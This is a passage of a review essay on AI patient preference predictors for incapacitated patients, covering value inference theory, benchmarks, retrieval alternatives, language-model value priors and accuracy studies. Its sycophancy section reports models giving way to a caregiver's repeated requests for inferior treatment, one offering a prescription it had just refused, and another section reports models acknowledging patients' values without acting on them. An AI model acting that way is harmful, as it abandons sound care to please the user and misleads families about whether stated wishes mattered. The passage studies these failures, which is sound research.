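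While the patient can still speak, one question can break the tie. Asking about the rehabilitation has an expected information gain of 0.47 bits about which candidate is right, while any question in which pain and dependence are equal has a gain of zero. If she says yes, the probability of "avoids dependence" rises from 0.5 to 0.88. But a program can find this question only if its value model already separates pain from dependence. If the model has a single term for burden, someone has to notice the difference first, perhaps because the patient says she couldn't bear to have her daughter wash her.

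### What behavior cannot settle

A different problem would remain even if someone could ask the patient every possible question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as two parts. A *reward function*, $R$, scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. A *planner*, $p$, turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's *policy*, $\pi$, a complete list of what they would do in every situation:

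$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only a person's policy (the choices they make) and has to infer their reward function (what they want) and their planner (how they turn wants into choices). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the person wants. A patient who refuses every operation might therefore have wanted all of them and have a planner that always produces refusals.

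The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but this doesn't help. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation of a person's behavior can be:

- The person wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and always picks the worst option.

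Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also leaves behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the explanation. So choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They don't prove this, and they measure simplicity by the length of a computer program, which depends somewhat on the programming language.

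A complete policy would be enough for a system that only has to predict what the patient would choose. The theorem matters when her choice might be a mistake. Earp and colleagues give the example of a patient whose morbid fear of needles kept them from consenting to intravenous drugs. In their view, a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) should not conclude from this that the patient would want to go without the drugs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they assign the fear to the planner, not the reward function. Most people would probably agree, but the refusals would look the same if the fear belonged to the reward function. The invented patient's horror of dependence is harder to classify, because one doctor might call it a deeply held value and another a fear she would get over within a month.

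Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs of this kind *normative assumptions*. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so people must share many such assumptions. The logistic formula's assumption that mistakes are random is one such assumption. It fails when mistakes are systematic, as when a patient keeps choosing CPR because she overestimates how often it works.

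Normative assumptions don't have to be very strong to be useful. Knowing a person's reasons for a choice, for example, can help us infer her values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet, either because she wants the money or because she is attracted to her opponent and wants him to win. If she called because her own cards are strong, she wants the money, but if she called because his confidence convinced her that he would win, she wants him to have it. Her reasoning distinguishes two motives that would lead to the same action. A patient can tell an interviewer how she reached a decision. Her explanation is also behavior, so using it requires assuming that people usually mean what they tell their doctors, which few would dispute.

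General knowledge about people also helps, mainly by ruling out absurd explanations of a patient's choices, such as that the patient enjoys pain for its own sake. It is less useful for deciding between plausible explanations, such as fear of pain and fear of dependence, because many people have both fears. Shared assumptions also have limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and other research in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

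### Four ways a situation can be new

An unforeseen situation can differ from the cases a patient discussed in several ways, and some are much harder to deal with than others.

| What is new | Example | What the prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment | She discussed ventilators and now needs dialysis | Whether dialysis has drawbacks that ventilators lack |
| The size of the trade-off | She judged gains of a few months and could now live ten years with severe disability | Whether she would trade at the same rate |
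| A relevant factor | She seems unconscious, but a brain scan suggests that she is aware | How much a factor she never considered would matter to her |
| The patient herself | After a stroke, she seems content with a life she had said she would refuse | Whether her earlier priorities still apply |

Choices about a treatment the person never discussed may be the easiest to predict. *Advance directives for medical care* (1991) asked outpatients about life-sustaining treatments in four conditions. Patients refused treatment 57% of the time for a coma with some chance of recovery, 79% for dementia, 85% for a persistent vegetative state and 87% for dementia combined with a terminal illness. Within each condition, refusal rates differed little even between very different treatments. A person's recorded answers about ventilators in advanced dementia are therefore probably a reasonable guide to their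 view of dialysis in advanced dementia, and a poorer guide to their view of ventilators after a treatable infection. But these figures are group averages, and some people object to a particular treatment in any condition. Age, self-rated health and other demographic features did not usefully predict specific choices in this study, which favors asking the individual.

Extreme trade-offs are riskier to predict, because the formula gives its most extreme probabilities where there is least evidence. Suppose all the invented patient's answers were about gains of less than a year and burdens of 5 or less. For ten extra years at a burden of 10, the model gives a utility of 0.2 × 120 − 0.6 × 10 = 18 and a probability of nearly 1 that she would accept. But she might refuse any life with a burden above 8, however long. A value model with that limit would fit her answers just as well and predict that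 she would refuse. The opinion surveys behind Shalowitz and colleagues' simple prediction rule showed that such limits are common enough to take seriously.

*Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* discusses covert awareness, in which some people remain aware after a severe brain injury but show no outward response. Most advance directives contain only general instructions, such as a wish to avoid life-sustaining treatment, and few people who write them have seriously considered this possibility. Patients who regain covert awareness are also often young or middle-aged, which makes them less likely to have a directive at all.

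In such a case, even a very clear value may not help. If the invented patient rated mental alertness 9 out of 10, that could be a reason to keep her alive, since she is alert, or equally a reason to let her die, since she might find being alert and unable to speak worse than being unconscious. A system could report both possibilities, but it would have to guess which one applies to her.

If illness has changed the patient herself, better records of her earlier answers can't show how much she has changed. Surrogates often look for clues in her current behavior. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness*, a systematic review, describes research in which most surrogates inferred a will to live from the patient's non-verbal behavior.

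In all four cases, the earlier question that sounds most like the new one can be a poor guide to the answer. *DVMap* (2026) trained language models to predict survey answers from people's demographic features, then tested them on values absent from the training data. Larger models did better, though the gains shrank above 4 billion parameters. Predictions generally improved more for questions close in meaning to the training questions, but some got worse when similar questions followed a different logic. Similarly, a patient who accepts severe pain to recover from surgery may refuse it when she is dying, although a search for her views on pain would turn up the same answer for both situations.

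### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models do when a person's past choices fit two explanations equally well. In one example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of those doctors happen to practice family medicine. A system might learn that the patient wants to be involved in decisions, or it might learn to recommend family doctors.

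The benchmark deliberately creates such coincidences between values and preferences, then reverses them in the test question. It uses eleven "deep" values, including justice, tradition and avoiding harm, and twenty pairs of opposite "shallow" preferences, such as formal or informal address. In one trial, a user choosing between AI legal assistants always picks the one that avoids harm and sends frequent updates over the one that corrects past errors and sends few. In the test question, one assistant avoids harm but sends few updates, and the other corrects errors and sends many. The language model has to predict which one the user would choose.

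Ashkinaze and colleagues made 400 such combinations of values, preferences and settings. Each prompt contained 20 or 40 examples followed by one test question. The *deep value generalization rate* is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the shallow preference. They also tried two variations on a smaller sample. In one, they asked the model for a short rationale before its answer, and in the other, they told it to follow the user's underlying values if these conflicted with shallow preferences.

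| Model | Standard prompt | Rationale first | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
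| **All models** | **0.30** | **0.25** | **0.33** |

Every model followed the shallow preference more often than the value. Larger models did no better overall than smaller ones from the same developer. Models followed the value somewhat more often in healthcare, finance and commerce than in other settings, and much more often when the value was tradition (a rate of 0.51) than for most other values. Asking for a rationale lowered the rate, apparently because the rationales often focused on the shallow features.

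The number of examples made no real difference, with rates of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.30. This is unsurprising, since forty examples with the same coincidence contain no more information about which explanation is right than five do. The rate shows which explanation a model assumes by default. A low rate under the standard prompt doesn't mean that the models were wrong, because the user's choices support both predictions equally. Someone choosing software may care more about how often it sends updates than about whether it prevents errors or corrects them. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value-based prediction isn't always the reasonable one.

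Even when explicitly instructed to follow the user's values, the models did so only a third of the time. In a separate check, Ashkinaze and colleagues stated which value a user preferred and asked which option the user would pick. In 200 trials, people chose the option that matched the value 91% of the time, and language models did so 95.3% of the time. In another check, people and models had to identify which option expressed which combination of value and preference, and they were right 98% and 98.7% of the time, respectively. These results suggest that the models could recognize values and apply them once named, but had trouble inferring them from the user's choices.

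Ashkinaze and colleagues gave people these checks but not the main test, so it is unknown whether people would have done better than the models on it. The models date from April 2025 or earlier and were not reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. There seem to be no published results for newer models.

A related experiment suggests that superficial preferences can still affect more than they should. *Remembered as Brief* (November 2026) tested five language models on questions whose right answer depends on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. When the memory contained neutral information about the user, the models almost never picked an option for the user without explaining the trade-off. When the memory included a preference for short answers, they did so in 3% to 38% of cases, depending on the model.

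For a medical system, the checks are the most useful part of Ashkinaze and colleagues' work. They suggest asking the patient what she values and putting her answer in the prompt, instead of having the model infer her values from her choices.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's emails, messages and other records contain evidence of what they would want, doctors and relatives should read that evidence themselves, and a P4 may have nothing to add. If the records contain no such evidence, Marchegiani argues, the P4's prediction is based on other people, like that of a patient preference predictor, but looks personal.

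She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. With life support, Alice might survive, but she would be completely paralyzed. In one version of the case, Alice had written to a close friend a month earlier that she couldn't think of anything worse than paralysis with severe brain damage. A P4 trained on her messages correctly predicts that she would refuse life support. But fine-tuning loses the context of the original message, which shows that the remark was recent and serious and came up in a long conversation with someone she trusted.

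In another version, Alice never wrote anything about illness, death or religion. The P4 still produces an answer that sounds just as authoritative. Fine-tuning spreads her messages across the model's weights, so no one can reliably trace an answer back to a particular message, and her family can't tell whether the answer came from her messages or from the base model's defaults.

Marchegiani considers mixed evidence the most realistic case. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that regards withdrawing life support from paralyzed people as a sin, and she often repeated its teaching. More recently, she confided her doubts to a friend but hid them from her family. A fine-tuned model will tend to reproduce her old view because it appears most often. Training longer on important sources, as Earp and colleagues suggest, would not help, because Alice expressed both views in private conversations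 with people close to her.

These objections are serious for fine-tuning but much less serious for prompting. A prompt can include each statement with its date and recipient, and a language model can take into account that the doubts are recent and that Alice had a reason to hide them from her family. Marchegiani replies that years of messages would not fit in a prompt. A search program reduces this problem by selecting the relevant messages first, and her own proposal depends on such a program.

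### The Patient Preference Retriever

Marchegiani proposes replacing the P4 with a *Patient Preference Retriever*, which would search a patient's records and show what the patient wrote. It would use vector search, a method that converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A doctor would type a question, and the program would return the passages closest to it in meaning, each quoted word for word with its date, context and a link to the original.

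In her example, the doctor asks whether Alice would want to be kept alive with severe brain damage and almost no chance of recovery. One group of results, which suggests that she might not, includes an email to her sister about not wanting to live "hooked up to machines", a message to friends about her fear of ending up in a coma, and her registration as an organ donor. The other group, which suggests that she might, contains a message about not wanting to leave her children alone, a comment on a news story about a miraculous recovery, and the sentence "My faith is a big part of who I am" from an email introducing herself to a colleague. Her relatives and doctors then weigh the evidence.

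A summary of a patient's messages could lose a decisive condition, so there is good reason to show people the original words. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) examined a similar failure, in which three language models had condensed a user's earlier conversations into notes. All three merged one of the user's requirements into a neighboring one, and none kept the sentence that explained how the user's work would be used and by whom.

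Marchegiani acknowledges that the retriever also has drawbacks. It could miss something relevant, and it would expose private matters more directly than a P4 would, including those of people the patient wrote to. For example, a search for the patient's views on life support might reveal an affair. She suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results before the family sees them. The retriever also leaves relatives with conflicting evidence and no answer. Marchegiani regards this as a strength, because a single answer would give them false certainty.

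But the retriever involves more inference than her description suggests. Alice's email about her faith doesn't mention medicine, so filing it under reasons for continuing treatment requires an assumption about what her faith implies. The organ donor registration is even weaker evidence, since many people who want every possible treatment are willing to donate their organs. In both cases, the program presents a small prediction about Alice as a search result.

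### Values that bear on a choice without naming it

Alice's faith is relevant to whether she would want life support but doesn't settle it. Many real decisions are probably like this, with a record that contains relevant values and past choices but never mentions the decision itself. Marchegiani counts religious and cultural values that shape medical choices as relevant evidence, which puts such cases on the "unnecessary" side of her dilemma. Yet Alice's email doesn't state whether she would want life support, so someone still has to infer that from her faith.

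Suppose the invented patient never discussed rehabilitation for her hip, but once wrote to a friend that she couldn't bear to have her daughter wash her. Suppose also that someone who mainly avoids dependence is four times as likely to write this as someone who mainly avoids pain. Her remark then raises the probability that she mainly avoids dependence from 0.5 to 0.8, and the predicted chance that she accepts painful rehabilitation from 50% to 73%. The prediction is useful because nobody could look up her answer, and her own words moved the estimate well away from an even split. The factor of four is made up, however, and a real system would need evidence for it.

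A search might also fail to find the remark, since a sentence about being washed is not close in meaning to a question about a broken hip. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports that good personalization depends less on how much a model knows about someone than on selecting the values relevant to each question. It adds that the same situation may make different values relevant for different people, though its own method uses one classifier to select them for everyone. For example, one patient with a broken hip may think about pain, while another may think about who will wash her.

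The fullest defense of the P4, by Earp and colleagues, appeared a month before Marchegiani's article, but it contains material for a reply. They want a P4 to infer a person's "underlying preference structure" and apply it to any situation, including, as in the middle case, those the person never discussed. They also expect a P4 to give reasons that people can check. In their example, a man named John once emailed a friend whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive like that. A P4 could cite this email, with its date, as a reason to think John would refuse treatment if he could not communicate with his family. Relatives could then read it and decide how much it matters. This would meet much of Marchegiani's objection about tracing answers to their source, although a language model may cite a real email that had little influence on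 its prediction.

Earp and colleagues recognize that a P4 may fall back on typical views from its original training, and they regard this as a technical problem that better fine-tuning could reduce. That may be true when a patient's record contains relevant evidence, but no method of training on the record can supply evidence it lacks.

Even then, a prediction based on other people may be useful. Shalowitz and colleagues argue that if nothing is known about a patient's wishes, it would probably help relatives and doctors to know that 90% of similar people in that situation want to be intubated. Marchegiani's objection still applies if the system presents this figure as the patient's own view. The system could avoid that by labeling the figure as an estimate about similar people and reporting separately how much the patient's own statements changed it.

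Earp and colleagues' strongest point is that surrogates also have to predict what the patient would want. According to the review of disorders of consciousness, surrogates who have no statements from the patient reason from the patient's personality and life story, concluding for instance that a patient "would not have been able to deal with illness or disability". A retriever would give relatives better evidence for such inferences, but they would still tend to assume that the patient shares their own wishes. Marchegiani's argument doesn't show that relatives would interpret Alice's messages more accurately than a language model that read the same messages. Researchers could test this by giving relatives the retrieved statements, with and without a prediction, and comparing their answers with what the patients themselves say.

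Even an accurate inference differs from a decision. Funer and Hempeler cite the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that an advance directive is more than evidence of what someone would choose. Writing one is itself a choice, and a preference inferred from remarks does not have the same moral weight.

While the patient can still speak, though, a prediction can help her make the decision herself. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal by Ballantyne and Style to let a P4 fill in a draft directive, which the patient then corrects and approves. The draft would show her situations she had never thought to discuss. Its suggested answers could also influence hers, so she should answer the important questions before seeing it.

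## How the language model's own priorities enter the prediction

A language model will predict a patient's choice even if she has said nothing relevant to it. The prediction then comes from the model's training, which acts like the prior in Bayes' rule, except that it is a prior nobody chose or can read.

### A prior that nobody wrote down

Both stages of training shape this prior. From its original training text, a model learns how novels, forums and medical guidelines describe people on ventilators. The later training, which uses ratings of its replies, rewards habits such as caution or agreeableness. Either stage could skew predictions about a patient, and it is hard to tell which one did. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, GPT-5.2 recommended more aggressive treatment for a heart patient than for a cancer patient, and the cause could be its training text or the later feedback. *LLMs Contain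 Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) argues that later training mostly changes style and leaves the values from the original text in place. The paper bases this on other research and on patterns across finished models, and does not compare models before and after the later training.

The invented patient shows how much such a default can matter. Suppose one language model behaves as if 80% of people put longevity first, and another as if 20% do. Each predicts whether she would accept six extra months at a burden of 5, after she has refused similar treatments:

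| Refusals so far | Chance of accepting, 80% default | Chance of accepting, 20% default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 28% |
| One | 45% | 18% |
| Three | 17% | 14% |

Three refusals nearly erase the difference between models with different starting assumptions, but only because those refusals bear directly on the question. In the treatments she was asked about earlier, pain and dependence rose together, so her answers can't show which she minded more. A model that starts with an 80% chance that she mainly avoids pain will predict a 27% chance that she accepts rehabilitation for her broken hip, while a model that starts at 20% will predict 73%. More answers of the same kind would not narrow this gap. The starting assumption therefore has the most influence in unforeseen situations, where a prediction would be most useful.

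The output doesn't show any of this, an objection Marchegiani made to the P4. A value model with an explicit prior at least lets us measure how much the person's answers changed the prediction, but a language model given those answers in a prompt produces only the final prediction.

### Twelve models and 25 physicians

Researchers can estimate a model's default priorities from its decisions. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas with the help of a language model, each with two defensible recommendations. Two physicians reviewed each dilemma. In one dilemma, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want all life-sustaining treatment, but several clinicians think the procedures have become disproportionate. The choice is between continued intensive care and comfort care.

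Each recommendation has a tag for whether it promotes, violates or doesn't affect four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). The researchers scored the tags +1, −1 and 0. For each value $v$, they subtracted one recommendation's score from the other's to get a difference $\Delta_v$, then fitted weights with the logistic formula:

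$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_A\Delta_A + w_B\Delta_B + w_N\Delta_N + w_J\Delta_J$$

Here $p$ is how often the model or the physicians chose the first recommendation. A final step converts the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

In January 2026, twelve language models answered every dilemma ten times, under instructions to advise as an experienced physician. Twenty-five American physicians answered each dilemma once. The table gives the physicians' combined result and six of the models:

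| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians combined | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29% | 16% | 11% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 19% | 67% | 6% | 8% |
| Grok 4 | 8% | 43% | 9% | 40% |
| GPT 5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% |

All twelve models gave autonomy a smaller share than the physicians did as a group. But the physicians also differed greatly from one another, with one giving autonomy a 17% share and another 81%. Eight of the models were no further from the physicians' combined profile than most individual physicians. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, were outliers, with autonomy shares of 6% to 13%.

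The models' answers also varied less than the physicians'. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and it was no less consistent where physicians disagreed. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat ten identical predictions as evidence about the patient, since a model with a fixed default would produce them too.

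The shares are approximate. When other physicians' tags replaced the originals, the top value changed for six of the twelve models, though the models' ranking by distance from the physicians stayed much the same. The shares also change with each version. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, whose autonomy share was 12%, twice that of GPT 5.2. The two models' usual recommendations differed in six of the 50 dilemmas. A hospital that updated its language model could therefore get different predictions for patients whose recorded answers hadn't changed.

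Giving advice is a different task from predicting a choice. A doctor may reasonably weigh a patient's wish against the harm it would do, but a system that applies substituted judgment has to follow the wish. A language model might set its own recommendation aside when told to predict, but this study didn't test that. It is still worrying that three models changed their recommendations only 23% of the time when the researchers reversed value-laden sentences in the dilemmas, for example by having a patient prefer the other treatment. The models changed their recommendations 3% of the time when simply asked again. Other facts in a dilemma may have justified some of the unchanged recommendations.

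### Acknowledging a value without acting on it

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* tested more directly how a patient's stated value affects a model's recommendation. Four models rated the aggressiveness of their own recommendations from 1 to 5 in one cancer case and one heart disease case. For eight of the twelve value statements, it was clear in advance whether the recommendation should become more or less aggressive. For instance, it should become less aggressive for a patient who puts quality of life first.

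| Model | Score with no stated values | Average change, in points | Statements with the expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

Every usable response to a value statement acknowledged the patient's values, even when the score didn't change. A family that checks whether the system mentions her values would therefore learn almost nothing about whether those values affected the result.

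The small average changes are weaker evidence of a problem than they look. The paper reports them as 3% to 7% of the maximum possible change, but 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale with a range of four is 13% to 27%. The averages also include statements that gave no reason to change the score, such as a wish to hear all the options, and a model that starts at 2 can fall by only one point. Gemini's score rose by two points when the patient put longevity first but stayed at 2 when she put quality of life first. Missing changes like this matter more than the averages, but they are still weak evidence because they come from two cases with one run of each.

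The study also tried six variations of the prompt, using GPT-5.2 and the heart case. Two of them raised the number of changes in the expected direction from four to five out of eight. One made the model score each treatment against several criteria, and the other made it state its own default leanings before recommending anything. Giving the model worked examples, or asking it to explain what it would recommend to a patient with opposite values, produced larger changes in score but no more in the expected direction. Having the model first list the patient's values slightly reduced the changes. Having it criticize its first answer had no effect, which is unsurprising because the criticism was never used to revise the answer. None of the differences was statistically significant.

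### When a relative describes the patient

A system for incapacitated patients will often get its information from a relative, and training can make language models too ready to agree with the user. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested for this tendency with 450 cases about older adults, children and animals. Each case has a treatment that clinical guidance supports and an inferior alternative. A language model played the caregiver, who either asked a neutral question or requested the inferior option, repeating the request for up to five turns. Another model judged the advice.

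The table covers cases in which the advice was appropriate when the caregiver first asked neutrally. It shows how often the advice became inappropriate within five turns:

| Model | Caregiver states no preference | Caregiver wants the inferior option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
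| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Depending on the model, 55% to 78% of the failures in the last column were responses that recommended or permitted what the caregiver wanted. The rest gave other kinds of bad advice. In one conversation, a parent asked for acid-suppressing medicine for a healthy baby who spat up often. Claude Sonnet 5 explained why the drug wouldn't help and refused. When the parent asked again, it repeated the risks but offered to write the prescription.

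The automatic judge probably overestimated the effect. Two medical trainees reviewed some of the conversations. In their ratings of a matched set, the caregiver's request raised failures by 20 and 17 percentage points, compared with 47 in the judge's ratings.

The most relevant comparison for surrogates used 112 of the cases about older adults, with either the patient or the patient's adult child requesting the same inferior option. By the fifth turn, the request had raised the failure rate by about 31 percentage points when it came from the patient and 30 when it came from the child. A patient's request states their own wishes, but under substituted judgment a child's request counts only if it reflects the patient's wishes. When the child wanted the inferior option, the models asked about the parent's wishes, or suggested checking them, in only 14% of the replies that Mishra and colleagues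 examined.

This study was also about advice, so it doesn't show how far a relative could shift a prediction. But relatives tend to assume the patient shares their wishes. A son who can't bear to lose his mother may sincerely describe her as a fighter, and in a prompt his description can look just like something she said herself. A system should record who made each statement, ask the son what his mother said and when, and make one prediction with his account and another without it.

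In the cases about children, an instruction to put the patient first reduced Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate under an inferior request from 64.8% to 48.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell only from 37.3% to 34.5%, which could be due to chance.

### Removing the person's answers

The simplest way to find a model's default prediction is to delete the patient's answers from the prompt and ask again. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale. The study built "digital twins", language models prompted with a person's answers to more than 500 questions, and compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy and shopping. It measured accuracy, which is how close predictions came to the real answers (1 is a perfect match), and correlation, which shows whether people who answered higher than others also got higher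 predictions.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None, with random answers instead of a language model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The 500 answers contributed little to the 0.748, since the model did nearly as well without them. The correlations show that the answers helped slightly to distinguish one person from another.

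An average error can also hide which people a model's default guess fits badly. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a personality questionnaire on behalf of 125 Facebook users after reading their posts. On openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.58 without the posts. Its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open. Most of the users scored high on openness, so a high guess was usually right. These are old models, but a hospital system with the same pattern would look accurate on average while failing patients with unusual wishes, who most need their wishes recorded.

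Such a test has to keep the rest of the prompt the same, because a model's default depends on the task. Trhlik and colleagues had five models choose between pairs of outcomes, either with no context or while writing something such as a news article or a Reddit post. Across these contexts, the highest implied exchange rate between two outcomes was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. The rate with no context was often an outlier, so a default measured with a bare question may not hold in a hospital's longer prompt.

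### Swapping in another person's answers

Another test replaces the patient's answers with someone else's. If the prediction stays the same, it probably didn't depend on anything particular to her. The result depends heavily on whose answers replace hers. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) tested a system that predicted categories from a user's history of labeled articles. Substituting a random user's history reduced accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, but a similar user's history reduced it by only 3.6 points, and a composite with matching category labels by 0.9. Most of what looked like knowledge of the individual in the random-user test was therefore knowledge of the topics.

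For the invented patient, a fair substitute would be someone of the same age and with the same illness who also refused the harsh treatment but gave different reasons and trade-offs. Even a careful match leaves some doubt. *Less Is Personal* (2026), which used several grades of substitute, cautions that such comparisons don't isolate the causal effect of a user's identity.

Swapping profiles can also reveal an unwanted effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that giving models a user's own profile made them agree with the user more often when they shouldn't have. Someone else's profile had no significant effect overall, so the extra agreement didn't come merely from having a profile in the prompt.

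### Comparing the spread of predictions

Defaults also tend to make predictions for different people too similar. If 40 of 100 patients would refuse a feeding tube and a system predicts refusal for only five, it is probably giving most patients its default answer. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers varied less than people's. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that a few profile facts predicted these twins' answers better than the real people's, and that supplying more personal information didn't seem to fix this.

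Some systems don't have this problem. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the typical spread of three models' answers was between 0.88 and 1.07 times that of people's answers. But a realistic spread doesn't show that each prediction belongs to the right person, because shuffling the predictions among people would leave the spread unchanged.

### Defaults that pass the tests

If a patient's wishes match the model's default prediction, deleting her answers won't change the prediction, whether or not the system uses them. Reversing her answers is more informative, because a system that uses them should then change its prediction.

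Stereotypes are harder to catch. Suppose a patient mentions that she goes to church, and this makes the model more likely to predict that she would want to continue life support. The system passes both the deletion test and the swap test because her words affected the result. But the model linked churchgoing to life support based on what it learned about other people, and that link may be wrong for her. Only she can confirm or correct it, which is a reason to show her such predictions while she can still answer.

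Checking one language model against another doesn't solve the problem either, because the models may share the same default priorities, as the low autonomy shares of all twelve suggest. If the hospital replaces the model after the patient has lost capacity, it can repeat every test on the new version, but if the two versions disagree about her, it can no longer ask her which is right.

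## How often predictions match people's choices

Researchers test these systems much as they test surrogates. They ask people who can still speak about hypothetical cases and compare the answers with the predictions. Earp and colleagues suggest adding a harder test, in which a system studies people who are close to losing capacity and uses their older records to predict their choices. Researchers would compare these predictions with what the patients chose shortly before losing capacity and, if they recovered, afterwards. So far, the tests have used simpler designs, and some have used simulated patients.

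### P4-DT

The test closest to the intended use involved P4-DT, a personalized predictor described in August 2026. In a test with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, P4-DT correctly predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices. Surrogates correctly predicted 55.0% on their own and 61.7% with P4-DT's help. P4-DT was 15 points more accurate when it used the patients' ratings, decisions in scenarios and free text than when it used their ratings alone.

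The percentages fit 49, 33 and 37 correct predictions out of 60, or five per pair. If all 60 predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for P4-DT would run from about 72% to 91%. But a system that has misunderstood a patient will tend to get several of her answers wrong, so five predictions about one person contain less information than five about different people. A standard correction reduces the sample size accordingly:

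$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $m$ is the number per person, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same person. With an invented but plausible $\rho$ of 0.3, the 60 predictions give as much information as about 27 independent ones, and the interval widens to 67–96%.

The surrogates' 55.0% accuracy is also well below the 68% average from earlier studies. Either these surrogates predicted unusually poorly or the questions were unusually hard for them, so P4-DT's lead might be smaller with other families.

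Its 81.7% is best compared with ACPAgent's match rate, which was 74.7%. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine in Singapore, cites 86.7% agreement for an early prototype, but that figure is ACPAgent's approval rate.

### Why surrogates gained so little

Surrogates who always copied P4-DT would have been right 49 times, 16 more than on their own. With its help, they were right only four more times, a quarter of the gain from copying it. They would be expected to do equally well by following P4-DT in a random quarter of the cases where they disagreed with it. The difference of four could also be chance, so the help may have made no difference.

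Overconfidence is a likely reason. In *I Wish I Knew*, more than 80% of older Swiss respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment "rather" or "very" well. Yet 27.3% of respondents were wrong about whether their partner would want CPR, and others said they had no idea. More confident respondents still did somewhat better: out of three treatment questions, those who claimed to know their partner's wishes very well got about 0.5 more answers right than those who claimed to know little. A surrogate therefore has some reason to trust their own judgment, but usually less than they think. A tool can improve a surrogate's accuracy only when the two disagree, which is when a confident surrogate is most likely to ignore it.

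Surrogates may also want to make the decision themselves. The subtitle of a 2022 study by Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, summarizes their view as "Good Idea, but I Should Decide How They Are Used". A wife who has known her husband for 40 years may reasonably think she knows things about him that are missing from the system's data.

Surrogates might be more willing to give up their own answer if they were told that the tool has been right about 80% of the time and people in their position about 55% of the time. But the tool would first need a reliable track record, and 12 pairs are too few to establish one.

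### Guessing the majority answer

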